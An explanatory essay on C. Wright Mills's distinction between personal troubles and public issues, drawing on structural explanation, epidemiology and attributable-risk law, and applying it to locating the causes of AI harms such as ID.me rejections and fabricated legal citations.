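# Personal Troubles and Public Issues: When an AI Harm Is One Person's Problem and When It Has a Shared Cause

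## Mills's distinction between personal troubles and public issues

In *The Sociological Imagination* (1959), the American sociologist Charles Wright Mills (1916–1962) distinguished "personal troubles" from "public issues". Roughly, a personal trouble arises in one person's own circumstances, and that person or people close by can fix it. A public issue comes from the way institutions work, and nobody can fix it one person at a time. A man who loses his job because he keeps turning up drunk has a personal trouble, while a man who loses his job along with a third of the workforce is caught up in a public issue, though the two may feel much the same about it.

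In 1997 the International Sociological Association asked its members which twentieth-century books had most influenced their own work. The resulting list, *Books of the XX Century*, ranks Mills's book second with 13 per cent of the votes, behind Max Weber's *Economy and Society*. Only 455 of 2,785 members took part, so the exact rank means little, but the book has clearly lasted.

Its first chapter, "The Promise", starts from a feeling that Mills thought was common in the 1950s, that private life is a series of traps. Mills used the word milieu for the part of the social world that a person experiences directly and can to some extent act on, such as a job, family or neighbourhood. Much of what happens inside a milieu has causes outside it. When investment falls, a man goes broke; when war comes, "an insurance salesman becomes a rocket launcher". Mills thought people lacked the habit of seeing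 how one person's biography and the history of a whole society affect each other. He called that habit the sociological imagination. Perhaps the most useful thing it does, in his view, is to separate personal troubles, which belong to a milieu, from public issues, which belong to the social structure.

Mills distinguishes troubles from issues by where they arise, whose values are threatened and where a remedy could lie. A trouble arises within a person's character and immediate relations with others. That person feels a threat to something he or she cherishes, and the problem can be stated and resolved within the person's own life and immediate setting, or milieu. An issue arises from the way institutions organise many milieux into a larger whole. It threatens a value that publics cherish, though they often argue about what that value really is and what threatens it, and the remedy has to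 involve the institutions.

Mills consistently links how a problem is stated to how it is solved. Anyone who describes mass unemployment as a large number of men with poor skills has already decided that the solution is to train them. On Mills's view, both the description and the solution are wrong.

### The four examples

The chapter's best-known passage is about unemployment. If one man in a city of 100,000 is out of work, Mills calls that a personal trouble and looks for the remedy in the man's character, his skills and the opportunities within his reach. If 15 million are out of work in a nation of 50 million employees, that is an issue: "The very structure of opportunities has collapsed." The unemployed are 0.001 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second. The comparison is loose, since the first group is inhabitants and the second is employees, but the gap is so wide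 that this hardly matters. One of the 15 million could still find work by moving to another town or learning another trade. Mills's point is that this remedy cannot work for all of them.

A husband and wife may have personal troubles in their marriage, but when 250 of every 1,000 marriages end within four years, Mills takes the rate as "an indication of a structural issue" in marriage, the family, and other institutions that affect them.

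Mills gives no rate for war. The personal problem of war is how to survive it, die in it with honour, make money out of it, or climb to a safe post in the military. Solving that problem does not answer the structural questions, which are what causes wars, what sort of men rise to command in them, and how they affect economic, political, family and religious institutions.

Mills's example of the city differs from his others because the personal solution works. A rich family can keep an apartment in the centre with a private garage, a house on a hundred acres forty miles out, and a helicopter to travel between them. Mills grants that most people with these things could solve many of the problems that the city causes in their own milieux. But that would not settle whether to break the city up, refurbish it, or evacuate and dynamite it, or who should decide. A problem can therefore be structural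 even though some individuals have bought their way out of it.

After giving his examples, Mills restates each as a conditional. "In so far as an economy is so arranged that slumps occur", unemployment has no personal solution, and in so far as war is inherent in the system of nation-states, the ordinary individual is powerless against the troubles it brings. The phrase "in so far as" makes the structural share of a problem a matter of degree and leaves open how large that share is in any particular economy or war.

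### Why a high count is evidence and not the definition

Mills distinguishes issues from troubles by more than the number of people affected, although his unemployment example, in which one case is a trouble and millions are an issue, could suggest otherwise. He writes that an issue, "unlike even widespread trouble", cannot very well be defined in terms of people's everyday surroundings, which implies that some widespread troubles are not issues. He gives no example, but grief at the death of a parent fits. Almost everyone goes through it, most people get through it with the help of family and friends, and no institutional reform would stop parents from dying.

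Conversely, a badly drafted nationality law might leave two hundred people without a passport. That is a tiny number in a large country, but none of them can fix the problem by being more careful or more able, while a legislature could fix it quickly by amending the law.

A high rate is still good evidence of a shared cause, because fifteen million unemployed people are unlikely to have become lazy or incompetent in the same few years. But Mills gave no test for how strong that evidence is or what else could produce the same rate.

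Retellings of Mills tend to lose the distinction between evidence and definition. In *Professional Sociology*, an admiring essay on Mills's career, Howard S. Becker gives the "famous dictum" as "personal troubles are public problems", and adds that being without a job is neither the result nor the fault of anything the unemployed have done. That may be true of nearly all the 15 million unemployed, but it is unproven for the one unemployed man in the city, whose character and skills Mills told his readers to look at. The sociologist Jerry Jacobs is more careful, writing in *Updating C. Wright Mills* (2021) that when millions of athletes suffer injuries, "we may be justified in seeking to identify systemic causes". On that wording, the number justifies a search, which might find no systemic cause.

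### Values and threats

Mills developed the part of the definition about values into a small scheme. He asked whether people cherish some set of values and whether they feel any threat to those values. The possible combinations of answers give four conditions.

| | They feel a threat | They feel no threat |
|---|---|---|
| **They cherish some values** | Crisis, either as a personal trouble or as a public issue | Well-being |
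| **They are not aware of cherishing any** | Uneasiness | Indifference |

Three of the four states become more extreme when all of a person's values seem to be involved. Crisis becomes panic, indifference becomes apathy, and uneasiness becomes what Mills called "a deadly unspecified malaise".

Troubles and issues share one cell of the table, so neither exists, in Mills's full sense, until somebody has a fair idea of what they value and what threatens it. He thought Americans in the 1930s could plainly see both. The slump was an economic issue "which was also a pack of personal troubles". The America of the 1950s seemed to him to belong in the bottom row. People felt vaguely that something was wrong, or felt little at all, and "many decisions of enormous structural relevance never become public issues". He considered it part of the social scientist's work to "translate indifference into issues,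 uneasiness into trouble", which in practice also takes complainants, journalists and courts.

To call a harm an "issue" is therefore to claim both that it comes from how institutions work and that a public feels something it values is under threat. The term *shared structural cause* covers only the first claim. It means a condition common to many people's situations that raises the rate of a bad outcome among them, whatever their individual differences. Such a cause can operate for years before any public notices it. Public attention is also a poor guide to the size of a harm. Jacobs points out that mass shootings in the United States receive heavy coverage while everyday gun violence, which is far more deadly, generally receives less.

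In a later chapter, Mills added that people may be wrong about which of their values are in danger. A researcher therefore has to ask what people believe is under threat, and from whom, as well as what is actually under threat. He thought an adequate answer to a problem would also identify the "levers" for changing the structure and the people who could pull them but are not doing so.

### Difficulties with the distinction

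Mills's unemployment figures are persuasive because they are extreme, but intermediate cases are harder to classify. How many of the 50 million have to be out of work before unemployment is more than a collection of troubles? Jacobs asks the general question and answers, "There is no clear line." A defender of Mills can correctly reply that a definition that does not rest on frequency needs no cut-off, but the practical problem remains. Someone looking at 250 divorces per 1,000 marriages still has to know whether 250 is a lot, and Mills gives no figure from an earlier decade or another country for comparison, whereas his unemployment example includes the contrasting case of one unemployed man in a city.

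Jacobs also observes that Mills uses the term "social structure" twice in the chapter without defining it. Jacobs supplies a broad definition that includes social institutions, economic systems, political arrangements and cultural values. Some 120 pages later, Mills wrote that most writers use the term to mean the combination of a society's institutions, classified by the functions each performs, such as political, economic, military or religious. He admitted that usage varied, but trusted that anyone who distinguished milieu from structure would recognise a structure when they saw one. His definition covers what structures consist of, but gives little help in deciding whether a particular arrangement, such as the hiring practice of a single large company, belongs to someone's milieu or to the structure around it. Mills also took the nation-state as his usual unit, because he thought that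 the effective means of power lay there. That unit is poorly suited to analysing a company whose product reaches people in dozens of countries.

A problem can be both a personal trouble and a public issue. A man who loses his job in a slump must still pay the rent. Mills plainly accepted this, as his remark about the 1930s shows, and Jacobs says explicitly that a problem that becomes a public issue is still a personal trouble. In Jacobs's example, an overweight man who blames his own diet is not entirely wrong. Attending to his own choices may be the likeliest way for him to lose weight, even though food companies have made bad choices cheap and easy. A problem's cause and its remedy can thus be at different levels, one structural and the other personal, depending on the person. Jacobs goes further when he describes public issues as "the same situations viewed from a different vantage point".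 Taken literally, that would make the lone unemployed man in Mills's example a public issue too, when viewed from the right vantage point, and the example's contrast would disappear. It seems safer to say that one event can have a personal and a structural part, and that either part can be negligible.

The most important objection to using the distinction is that Mills, and sociologists after him, too readily find structural causes for personal troubles. McLaughlin argues in *Neil McLaughlin on C. Wright Mills and Sociology’s Nightmare* that students love the sociological imagination because it seems to explain every personal problem. He replies that some troubles arise from biology, chance, character, family dynamics or individual choice, and he thinks introductory classes do not encourage students to say so. The sociologist John Brewer, interviewed in Social Science Space's *John Brewer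 on C. Wright Mills* (2015), reads Mills as obliging sociologists to turn people's private troubles into public issues. Researchers who accept that obligation have a professional incentive to look for structural causes and to stop looking once they find one.

Defenders of Talcott Parsons, the theorist of social systems whom Mills mocked at length in his second chapter, make a more theoretical version of the complaint. They say that Mills saw causation as running only from society to the individual, and treated institutions mainly as means by which some people dominate others. For Parsons, institutions last because people share norms and adjust to one another's expectations, so individuals and structures shape each other. His defenders add that if people are merely the products of a structure, it is unclear who could change it.

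Mills answers some of this. He wrote that every individual contributes, "however minutely, to the shaping of this society", which is hard to reconcile with one-way causation and partly solves the puzzle. His closing advice in the book, quoted in full in Smith's *C. Wright Mills* (1999), is that "many personal troubles cannot be solved merely as troubles". The word "many" leaves open that some can be. Jacobs also finds him wary of blaming society for everything.

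But the text gives the critics some grounds for their objection. Early in the first chapter, Mills wrote that structural transformations "usually" lie behind personal troubles, and he offered no count to support this claim about proportions. Even Becker, who calls *The Sociological Imagination* one of the best books sociology has produced, concedes that Mills often claimed more than his evidence supported. This criticism applies less to Mills's definitions than to his habit of overclaiming, because the definitions allow that a given problem may be wholly personal, so each case has to be investigated.

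The opposite mistake is at least as common outside sociology departments. Smith notes that governments tend to present public issues as private troubles, so that people without work appear to be at fault for not finding any. Social workers and teachers can make the same mistake without any political motive, because they always work with individuals who have particular histories, and the individual is the part of the problem they can help with.

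### Terms for AI systems

Both mistakes are possible when an AI system has harmed someone, and telling them apart requires a few terms. A *model* is the trained system that produces the outputs of a product such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applications. Its parameters, often billions of numbers, determine how it turns an input into an output. *Training* sets those numbers. Software runs the model on a very large number of examples and adjusts the parameters slightly each time to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. After training, the parameters usually stay fixed, so everyone using the same version relies on the same numbers.

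A *prompt* is the input that the model receives on a given occasion. It includes whatever the user typed or attached, and often instructions that the company running the product has added and the user never sees. The *developer* is the organisation that trains the model. The *deployer* puts the model to a particular use, with its own settings and instructions, such as an employer that uses it to screen applicants or a clinic that offers patients a chatbot. One company can be both developer and deployer. An *AI incident* is a recorded event in which the use of an AI system led, or nearly led, to harm.

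In Mills's terms, a user's milieu includes the question they typed, the answer they received and what they did with it. The model's parameters and the deployer's hidden instructions lie outside that milieu, and they also shape the answers given to other people the user will never meet.

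## What makes a shared cause the better explanation

A woman loses her job in a slump. Her family wants to know why it happened to her, and an economist wants to know why it is happening to so many people. The two questions can have different correct answers. Suppose her employer laid off its newest staff and she had joined last. That explains why she was laid off and a colleague wasn't, but not why the firm was cutting jobs, or why thousands of other firms did the same that year.

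Mills left his readers to tell the two kinds of answer apart by judgement. Later philosophers and epidemiologists worked out more exact methods.

### The alternatives behind a why-question

A *contrastive* explanation accounts for why one thing happened rather than a particular alternative. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel used the idea in *Forms of Explanation* (1981) to separate individual from structural explanations, and Haslanger's *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (2015) develops one of his examples.

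A teacher with a class of 50 decides before the exam to grade on a curve, with one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A. Most people would say she got it because her exam paper was original and thoughtful. Garfinkel thinks that answer is inadequate, because under the curve her paper also had to be the best in the class. If ten students had written original and thoughtful papers, nine of them would still have got a B.

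So far the explanation is still about Mary, though it now compares her with others. A different question is why one student got an A rather than ten. The teacher had decided in advance to give only one, and no student's paper could have changed that. Haslanger also asks why Mary got an A when Barack Obama did not. The answer is that Mary had registered for the class and sat the exam. Each of these answers is correct only for the question it addresses.

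Haslanger argues that the questioner chooses the contrast but the facts limit the possibilities, so the choice between a personal and a structural explanation is not just a matter of taste. If each of the 50 students could independently get an A, a B or a C, there would be 3^50 possible sets of results, or about 7 × 10^23. The curve permits about 3 × 10^15 of them, or roughly one in 230 million. Garfinkel calls this kind of restriction a structural condition. It holds whether or not the person asking about Mary knows about it, and anyone who ignores it is explaining her grade by contrast with alternatives that could not have happened.

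The same reasoning supports Mills's doubts about retraining as a cure for mass unemployment. With 50 million people competing for 35 million jobs, if one man gets a job by learning a new trade, somebody else goes without it. The comparison is only approximate, because the number of jobs is less fixed than the grades are. A better-trained workforce might attract some investment. The comparison works best in a deep slump, when employers already have more skilled applicants than they can use.

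### How a structure explains

Haslanger claims that we can sometimes best explain what happens to a thing by explaining what happens to something larger that contains it. She imagines throwing her dog a ball with a treat inside. The ball rolls down a hill into a gully. Saying that the treat was in the ball and the ball rolled into the gully is much easier than tracing the treat's path inch by inch, and Haslanger argues that it is also a better explanation. It would still hold if she had thrown the ball higher or the wind had been stronger, and it shows that she could have saved the treat by catching the ball.

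If she had thrown a loose handful of treats, one treat's being part of the handful would explain almost nothing about where it landed, because the treats do not constrain one another. Many people with the same misfortune may be just as unconnected, unless something constrains them all, as the curve constrains the students.

Her main social example is a couple, Lisa and Larry, who are equally talented, educated and experienced, and have no prejudices about who should do what at home. They have a baby and cannot afford decent childcare. In their community women earn on average 75 per cent of what men earn, so it makes sense for Lisa to be the one who gives up work. Other couples reason the same way. Employers come to expect women to leave and so offer them less, which gives the next couple the same reason to make that choice.

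Lisa quit because she wanted what was best for her family, but that doesn't explain why she quit and Larry did not, since he presumably wanted the same thing. It also doesn't explain why her neighbour Mona, who grew up in very different circumstances and has a different temperament, made much the same choice. Haslanger borrows a distinction from the philosopher Fred Dretske between a *triggering* cause, which makes something happen at a particular moment, and a *structuring* cause, which explains why the trigger has this result and not another. When the Queen enters a room and her subject Clyde stands up, her entrance triggers his standing, and the rules of etiquette explain why he stands instead of clapping. Similarly, Lisa's decision triggers her leaving work, and the pay gap and the lack of childcare are among the structuring causes.

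Lisa and Larry are hypothetical, and Haslanger assumes they have none of the differences in talent and attitude that a critic might suggest. The example therefore shows how a structure could produce a pattern without personal differences, but it doesn't show how much of any real pay gap arises this way.

Ross (2023), in *What is social structural explanation?*, keeps Haslanger's idea of constraint but drops the claim about parts and wholes. Ross uses another of Haslanger's examples, a poor factory worker called Jason who takes the first bus of the day to a 6 a.m. shift. The city cuts the route to save money. Jason has no other way to travel and his manager has no other shift to offer, so he loses his job. He was part of a transport system, but also of a family, a church and the population of the Earth, and none of those explains the loss. Being part of something is too common to explain it.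 The part-whole relation is also hard to test causally, because nobody can move the ball without also moving the treat inside it.

Ross's replacement comes from the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation. Roughly, one thing is a cause of another if changing the first, with suitable background conditions in place, would change the second. If the city restores the bus, Jason, who wants to go to work, keeps his job. If the bus had been running and Jason had chosen not to take it, his choice would explain the job loss. Ross calls structure and choice interacting causes, like the battery and the switch in a flashlight, which lights only when the battery is in and the switch is on.

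Even if both are needed, Ross argues that the structure can be called the main cause because it acts as a constraint. It limits which outcomes are possible, lies outside the process it limits, changes slowly compared with people's choices, and shapes the outcome without triggering it. An extreme constraint leaves no choice, as with Jason, while a less extreme one only makes some options much harder. People without cars can walk five miles to buy fresh vegetables, but fewer will do that than will walk one mile. The structure then changes how often an outcome occurs across a population, even though nobody had to act as they did.

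The first of these features, how far a condition narrows people's options, seems to matter most to the argument. Slow change alone does not make something a social structure, since a person's height also changes slowly. Researchers can investigate this narrowing by looking at what happens when the condition changes.

In a blog post about the paper, Ross (2023) concludes that structures, "and not individuals and their choices", are the targets to change. That is right if the aim is to stop people losing their jobs when the city cancels buses. It is less obviously right for Jason the morning after, because a lift from a colleague would help him sooner than a campaign to restore the route, although the lift would not help the other passengers.

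### Causes of cases and causes of incidence

Epidemiologists met the same problem with real data. In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that the causes of individual cases of a disease may differ from the causes of its incidence, the rate at which new cases appear in a population. Doctors ask why this patient got this disease at this time, and researchers try to answer by comparing sick people with healthy ones. But such a comparison can only reveal causes that vary among the people in it.

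Rose imagined a country in which everyone smokes 20 cigarettes a day. Researchers there compare people who have lung cancer with people who do not. They find that both groups smoke the same amount but differ in inherited susceptibility, and conclude that lung cancer is a genetic disease. In one sense they are correct, because genes determine which of these smokers fall ill, but they have missed why the country has so much lung cancer. Comparing individuals within a group cannot reveal a cause to which everyone in it is exposed, and the more widespread a cause is, the less it helps to explain who gets the disease.

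Rose's real example was blood pressure in two groups of middle-aged men, Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. Blood pressure varied about as much within one group as within the other, and Rose thought the reasons might be much the same in both, mainly genetic. But the whole distribution was higher in London. Somebody could work out exactly why one civil servant had higher blood pressure than another and learn nothing about why high blood pressure was common in London and absent among the nomads.

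The remedy is to compare the population with other populations, or with itself in other years. Rose's example was soft drinking water, which some researchers suspected of contributing to heart disease. Within Scotland, where all the water is soft, there was no visible relation between a town's water and its death rate from cardiovascular disease. Across the United Kingdom, towns with softer water did have higher death rates, and the correlation between water hardness and death rate was −0.67. Rose called the effect only "possibly adverse", and rightly, since towns with soft water may differ from towns with hard water in other ways.

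In *Economic and social determinants of disease*, Marmot comments on Rose and mentions a further risk of comparing populations. A country with many smokers may have a lot of lung cancer, but that alone doesn't show that the smokers are the people who get it. Assuming that they are is what epidemiologists call the ecological fallacy. It is the reverse of the mistake in Rose's smoking country, and avoiding both mistakes takes evidence from within groups and between them.

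Marmot also gives two figures from the first Whitehall study of British civil servants. Age, smoking and grade of employment together explained only 7 per cent of the variation between individuals in deaths from lung cancer, yet 95 per cent of those deaths were among smokers. Both can be true because most smokers do not die of lung cancer, so knowing that a man smokes is a poor way to predict whether he will. The 95 per cent figure depends partly on how many of the men smoked. If 95 per cent of them had, it would not be evidence that smoking raised the risk. The figures do show that a factor can be present in almost all cases and still be nearly useless for predicting which individuals will be affected.

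A small risk to many people can also produce more cases than a large risk to a few. In the figures Rose used for Down's syndrome, the rate was 0.7 per 1,000 births for mothers under 30 and 13.1 per 1,000 for mothers aged 40 to 44. But because mothers under 30 had 78 per cent of all births, they had 51 per cent of the affected babies, compared with 13 per cent for mothers aged 40 and over. Anyone who looked only for unusually vulnerable individuals would have missed most of the cases.

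### The excess share of cases

When there is a good comparison group, a simple formula gives the share of cases that a common cause has added. Let R₁ be the risk among people exposed to the suspected cause, meaning the proportion who suffer the outcome in a given period, and let R₀ be the risk that the same people would have run without it. The *relative risk*, RR, is R₁ divided by R₀. Of all the cases among the exposed, the share in excess of what would have occurred anyway is

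excess share = (R₁ − R₀) / R₁ = (RR − 1) / RR.

In Mills's slump, 30 per cent of 50 million employees, or 15 million people, are out of work. If the rate in ordinary times would have been 3 per cent, or 1.5 million people, the relative risk is 30/3 = 10 and the excess share is 9/10. On that assumption, 13.5 million of the unemployed are excess cases.

The 3 per cent is an assumption, and the answer depends on it.

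| Ordinary unemployment | Relative risk at 30% actual unemployment | Excess share | Excess unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 90% | 13.5 million |
| 6% | 5 | 80% | 12 million |
| 10% | 3 | 67% | 10 million |
| 15% | 2 | 50% | 7.5 million |

The slump remains a large part of the explanation on every row, so Mills's example does not need an exact figure for ordinary times.

The formula also requires that the comparison isolate the cause. If the ordinary 3 per cent comes from a decade when fewer young people were looking for work, the change in the workforce, rather than the slump, may explain some of the excess. Even a perfect calculation would not show which 13.5 million people are out of work because of the slump. The 15 million may include both a man who drinks and would have lost his job in any year and a careful, skilled worker whose factory closed, and a count of the unemployed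 does not distinguish between them.

### From a share of cases to one person's case

Courts often have to decide what caused one person's injury. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant must show that the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a cause of the injury, which lawyers commonly take to mean a probability above 50 per cent. The excess share is above 50 per cent exactly when the relative risk is above 2. Some judges have therefore treated a doubling of the risk as the threshold for proving a case with statistics.

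Schachtman Law (2011), a lawyer's blog, quotes an early statement of the rule from *Cook v. United States* (1982), a case about Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, in people who had received the swine flu vaccine. The federal court in California reasoned that if vaccinated people had more than twice the risk of unvaccinated people, there was "a greater than 50% chance" that the vaccine was responsible for a given case, which met the claimant's burden of proof. Judge Kozinski (1995), in a federal appeal over limb defects in two children, looked for evidence that the drug Bendectin "more than doubles the risk of birth defects" when women take it during pregnancy.

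Defence lawyers liked the rule because it could defeat claims based on a smaller increase in risk. According to Schachtman Law, they quickly took up a passage that seemed to endorse it in the 1994 first edition of the American judges' manual on scientific evidence. But in 1999 a federal appeals court rejected a trial court's use of a doubling analysis in the Three Mile Island litigation.

If 90 out of 100 cases are excess and nothing distinguishes one from another, a case picked at random has a 90 per cent chance of being an excess case. This makes the rule attractive, but an excess case is not the same as a case that the exposure helped to cause. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, illustrate the difference with an example about leukaemia.

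A nuclear test exposes a group of soldiers to radiation. Over the next 20 years 24 of them develop leukaemia, where 18 cases would have been expected without the radiation. The relative risk is 24/18, or about 1.33, and the excess share is 6/24, or 25 per cent. Greenland and Robins describe two ways this could have happened. The radiation may have caused mutations in six soldiers, who then fell ill, without changing the others' risk, in which case it harmed six of the 24. Or it may have brought everyone's leukaemia forward by five years. There would still be six excess cases, because six soldiers who fell ill in the last five years of the period would otherwise have done so after it ended. But the radiation would have harmed all 24, because the other 18, who would have developed leukaemia within the 20 years anyway, also developed it earlier.

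A larger study would not help to choose between the two stories, because they differ in how radiation produces leukaemia and not in how many people get it. Yet a court that required a doubled risk would turn away all 24 claimants in either case, even if every one had lost five years of healthy life. That is hard to reconcile with the courts' own idea of causation. As *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* explains, they count an exposure as a cause if without it the injury would not have happened, or would have happened later.

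Greenland and Robins conclude that using the excess share as the probability of causation is biased against the claimant. If the exposure never protects anybody, the true proportion of cases to which it contributed can equal or exceed the excess share. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, reasonably concludes that a relative risk above 2 supports a probability above 50 per cent if the claimant is typical of the people studied and no other evidence points either way. A relative risk below 2 leaves the question open. Eleven years after the paper with Robins, Greenland (1999) complained in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* that the error of treating the excess share as the probability of causation had entered judicial precedents and legislation.

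The 90 per cent for Mills's slump is an average over 15 million people, so it applies only to someone typical of them. The chance that the man who drinks would have kept his job in a normal year is much lower, and the skilled worker's chance is higher. Some of the 1.5 million ordinary unemployed might also have kept their jobs for another year without the slump. If the slump saved nobody's job, it put at least 13.5 million people out of work, or out of work sooner than they would have been.

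One possible solution, proposed by the American senator Orrin Hatch, is to give each exposed person with the disease the full compensation multiplied by the attributable fraction, which is a quarter for the leukaemia cases. The total would equal full compensation for six people. If the radiation harmed only six, each of them would get a quarter of what they were owed, and 18 people would get money for an illness it had not caused. If it harmed all 24, everyone would get too little, unless the award also took account of how much sooner the radiation had made them ill. When two causes produce a disease only in combination, the shares attributed to them can add up to more than 100 per cent.

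### The objection that structures act only through people

Methodological individualists hold that a good explanation in social science refers only to facts about individuals and how they interact. They would attribute each dismissal during a slump to a manager who could give reasons for it, rather than to the slump itself. On this view, a structural explanation is at best a summary of many individual ones.

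Haslanger quotes a version of the complaint from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, who say individualists cannot see how structural factors could affect people "other than by coming into their consciousness". If Lisa quits because she believes that she will earn less than Larry, her belief moves her, and the pay gap itself seems to add nothing to the explanation. Marmot imagines the same argument in public health, that infected water makes nobody ill until somebody drinks it or uses it to make up a baby's milk.

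Even if all of that is true, the structural explanation can still be the better one for some questions. *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (Jackson and Pettit, 1992) disputes the assumption, which it attributes to the social theorist Jon Elster, that more detail always makes an explanation better, other things being equal. Jackson and Pettit's alternative is called program explanation. A general condition can make it certain, or very likely, that some detailed cause will bring about a result, without settling which one. When boiling water cracks a sealed flask, one group of molecules starts the crack, but if those had missed, others would have started it. Somebody who knows only about the molecules knows how this crack began, but not that the flask was going to crack anyway. Likewise, a manager who refused to sack anyone in a slump might have saved this month's jobs but bankrupted the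 firm by spring.

Haslanger finds program explanation inadequate and gives a different reply. She accepts that the pay gap affects Lisa's decision through her beliefs. But the pay gap helps explain why Lisa has those beliefs, and why Mona acts on similar ones. Structures can also restrict people without influencing what they think. A cook without a steamer cannot make idli, the steamed South Indian cakes, however much she wants to, and Jason's bus will not come, whatever he believes.

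In Marmot's example, a study of which children in a village fall ill may find that those whose families boil their water do better, and so lead to useful advice about boiling. A comparison of villages may lead to a clean water supply. An individualist can describe every case of illness correctly without ever asking why some villages have more illness than others.

The individualist can fairly ask anyone who blames a structure to explain how it affects people, whether through their money, their information or the options open to them. Ross points out that researchers often establish a cause before they know the steps in between, as randomised trials do. But when those steps are unknown, the evidence that changing the structure changes the outcome has to be stronger. Haslanger concludes that structural explanations are in many ways preferable to individualistic ones, which seems too strong,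 because by her own account triggering and structuring causes explain different things. For example, the grading curve is the better explanation of why there was only one A, but it is a poor explanation of why Bob did not get it.

### A two-way substitution test

Ross's flashlight example suggests a way to test a particular case. You can find out what the switch does by flipping it with the battery in, and what the battery does by removing it with the switch on. The equivalent for a person and a setting is to change the person while keeping the setting the same, then change the setting while keeping the person the same.

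In Mills's distinction, the man who loses his job because he keeps turning up drunk has a personal trouble. A sober colleague in the same post would keep it, and the man would probably lose a job at a similar firm too, so the better explanation is personal. Jason's case is different because another punctual worker without a car would also have lost the job. Jason would have kept it if his bus were still running, which makes the cancelled route the better explanation.

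| | Changing the setting alters the outcome | Changing the setting makes little difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Changing the person alters the outcome** | Both matter, and may depend on each other | The better explanation is personal |
| **Changing the person makes little difference** | The better explanation lies in the setting | Look for another cause, or for chance |

A result in the bottom left cell points to a shared structural cause only if many people share the setting. One bullying manager may drive out every assistant he has, whatever they are like, but his firm can solve the problem by removing him.

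The substitutions have to be realistic. A worker with a car would have kept Jason's job, so the tester must state whether owning a car counts as part of the person or part of the setting. Nearly any misfortune would disappear in a sufficiently different world, so the useful comparison is with a setting that somebody could bring about. By Rose's reasoning, that setting may have to come from another place or year, because everyone nearby may share the same exposure.

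When places are limited, the test should be applied to the total as well as to the individual. If a class is graded on a curve that allows only one A, and Mary gets it, replacing her with a weaker student would give the A to someone else but leave the number of As the same. Removing the curve can change that number.

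## Where an AI failure can originate: user, deployer, model or institution

The substitution test has two parts, a person and a setting. When an AI system fails, the setting has several layers, and different organisations control them. A chatbot's answer depends on what the user typed, the instructions the deployer added, the model's parameters, and how the developer trained and tested it. The consequences then depend on the rules and pressures of the court, school or company where somebody acts on the answer. A change to any of these might have prevented the harm, so an investigator has to vary them one at a time.

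Classifications of AI harm tend to focus on who gets hurt rather than where the failure originated. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and grouped the harms under five themes: representational harms, such as stereotyping; allocative harms, such as losing a job opportunity; quality-of-service harms, where a product works worse for some groups; harms between individuals; and harms to society. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) argues that every type of harm has an individual and a societal form. Following the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, it compares AI with pollution. One release of waste from a refinery may do little damage, but many releases add up, and laws built around individual rights deal badly with the cumulative damage.

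A harm to one person can have a shared cause. Thomas and Bartolo describe Bill Baine, who went without unemployment benefits for months because the identification service ID.me did not recognise his face and he could not get through to the online appointment meant as the alternative. A journalist guessed that his internet connection was the problem, and Baine got his approval after travelling to another town to use a library computer. If the guess was right, the trigger was Baine's own connection, but a service with no working alternative will also shut out other people with bad connections. The number of people receiving benefits fell by 40 per cent in the three weeks after ID.me was introduced. Some of those who stopped receiving them were presumably fraudsters, but it is unclear how many were legitimate claimants.

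Conversely, a societal harm can originate with one person. For example, someone with a convincing fake video could damage an election.

### Five levels and their substitutions

| Level | What people share, and with whom | Substitution that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| User's conduct | Usually nothing beyond one user's own habits | Another ordinary user, with the same product and task |
| Deployer's settings | Hidden instructions, thresholds and data feeds, shared by everyone that deployer serves | Another deployer of the same model |
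| Model | Parameters, shared by everyone whose product runs on that version | Another model, with the same user and settings |
| Developer's training and release choices | Data, methods, default settings and testing, shared by users of all the models made that way | A model from a developer that chose differently |
| Institution or market | Rules, deadlines and incentives, shared by everyone the institution deals with, whichever product it buys | Another institution using the same product |

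The model and the developer have separate rows because a company can replace a model without changing how it makes models. If a fault disappears in the next version, it was probably in the old version's parameters. If it keeps coming back, the cause is more likely to be the training data or the testing before release.

One way to judge whether a failure originated with the user is to ask whether it would still have happened with an ordinary user in their place. The comparison should not be with an expert who distrusts every answer, because such a user would have avoided almost any failure. If most ordinary users would have made the same mistake, one user's carelessness explains little, and the product probably encourages the mistake.

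The substitution at this level also has to change what the user did while keeping fixed anything the user cannot change. If a camera system works for a light-skinned person and fails for a dark-skinned one, swapping the two people changes the outcome because the system treats them differently, so the failure is not the second person's own trouble.

A single failure may require causes at several levels, and these levels cannot always be separated when a system learns from its users' behaviour. In the cases below, they can mostly be told apart.

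### Fabricated legal citations

A language model writes text that resembles its training text, and it can produce a convincing case name, court and date for a case that doesn't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one of the first known examples, a lawyer cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls expecting the publicity to keep many lawyers from making the same mistake, and calls that assumption naive.

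The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such cases. It held 149 cases on 9 June 2025 and 690 on 16 December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal-technology company Vaquill. The database grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and has grown by about five a day since.

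Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database generally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that somebody relied on invented material. It leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed, so it undercounts them. Its growth is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers draft with AI. Suppose they draft 100,000 in a year, the model invents an authority in 5 per cent of them, and lawyers catch 98 per cent of the inventions, leaving 100 bad filings. If use rises to 500,000 filings, the model invents authorities at the same rate, and lawyers catch 99 per cent, the number of bad filings rises to 250, even though the share of inventions that lawyers miss has halved.

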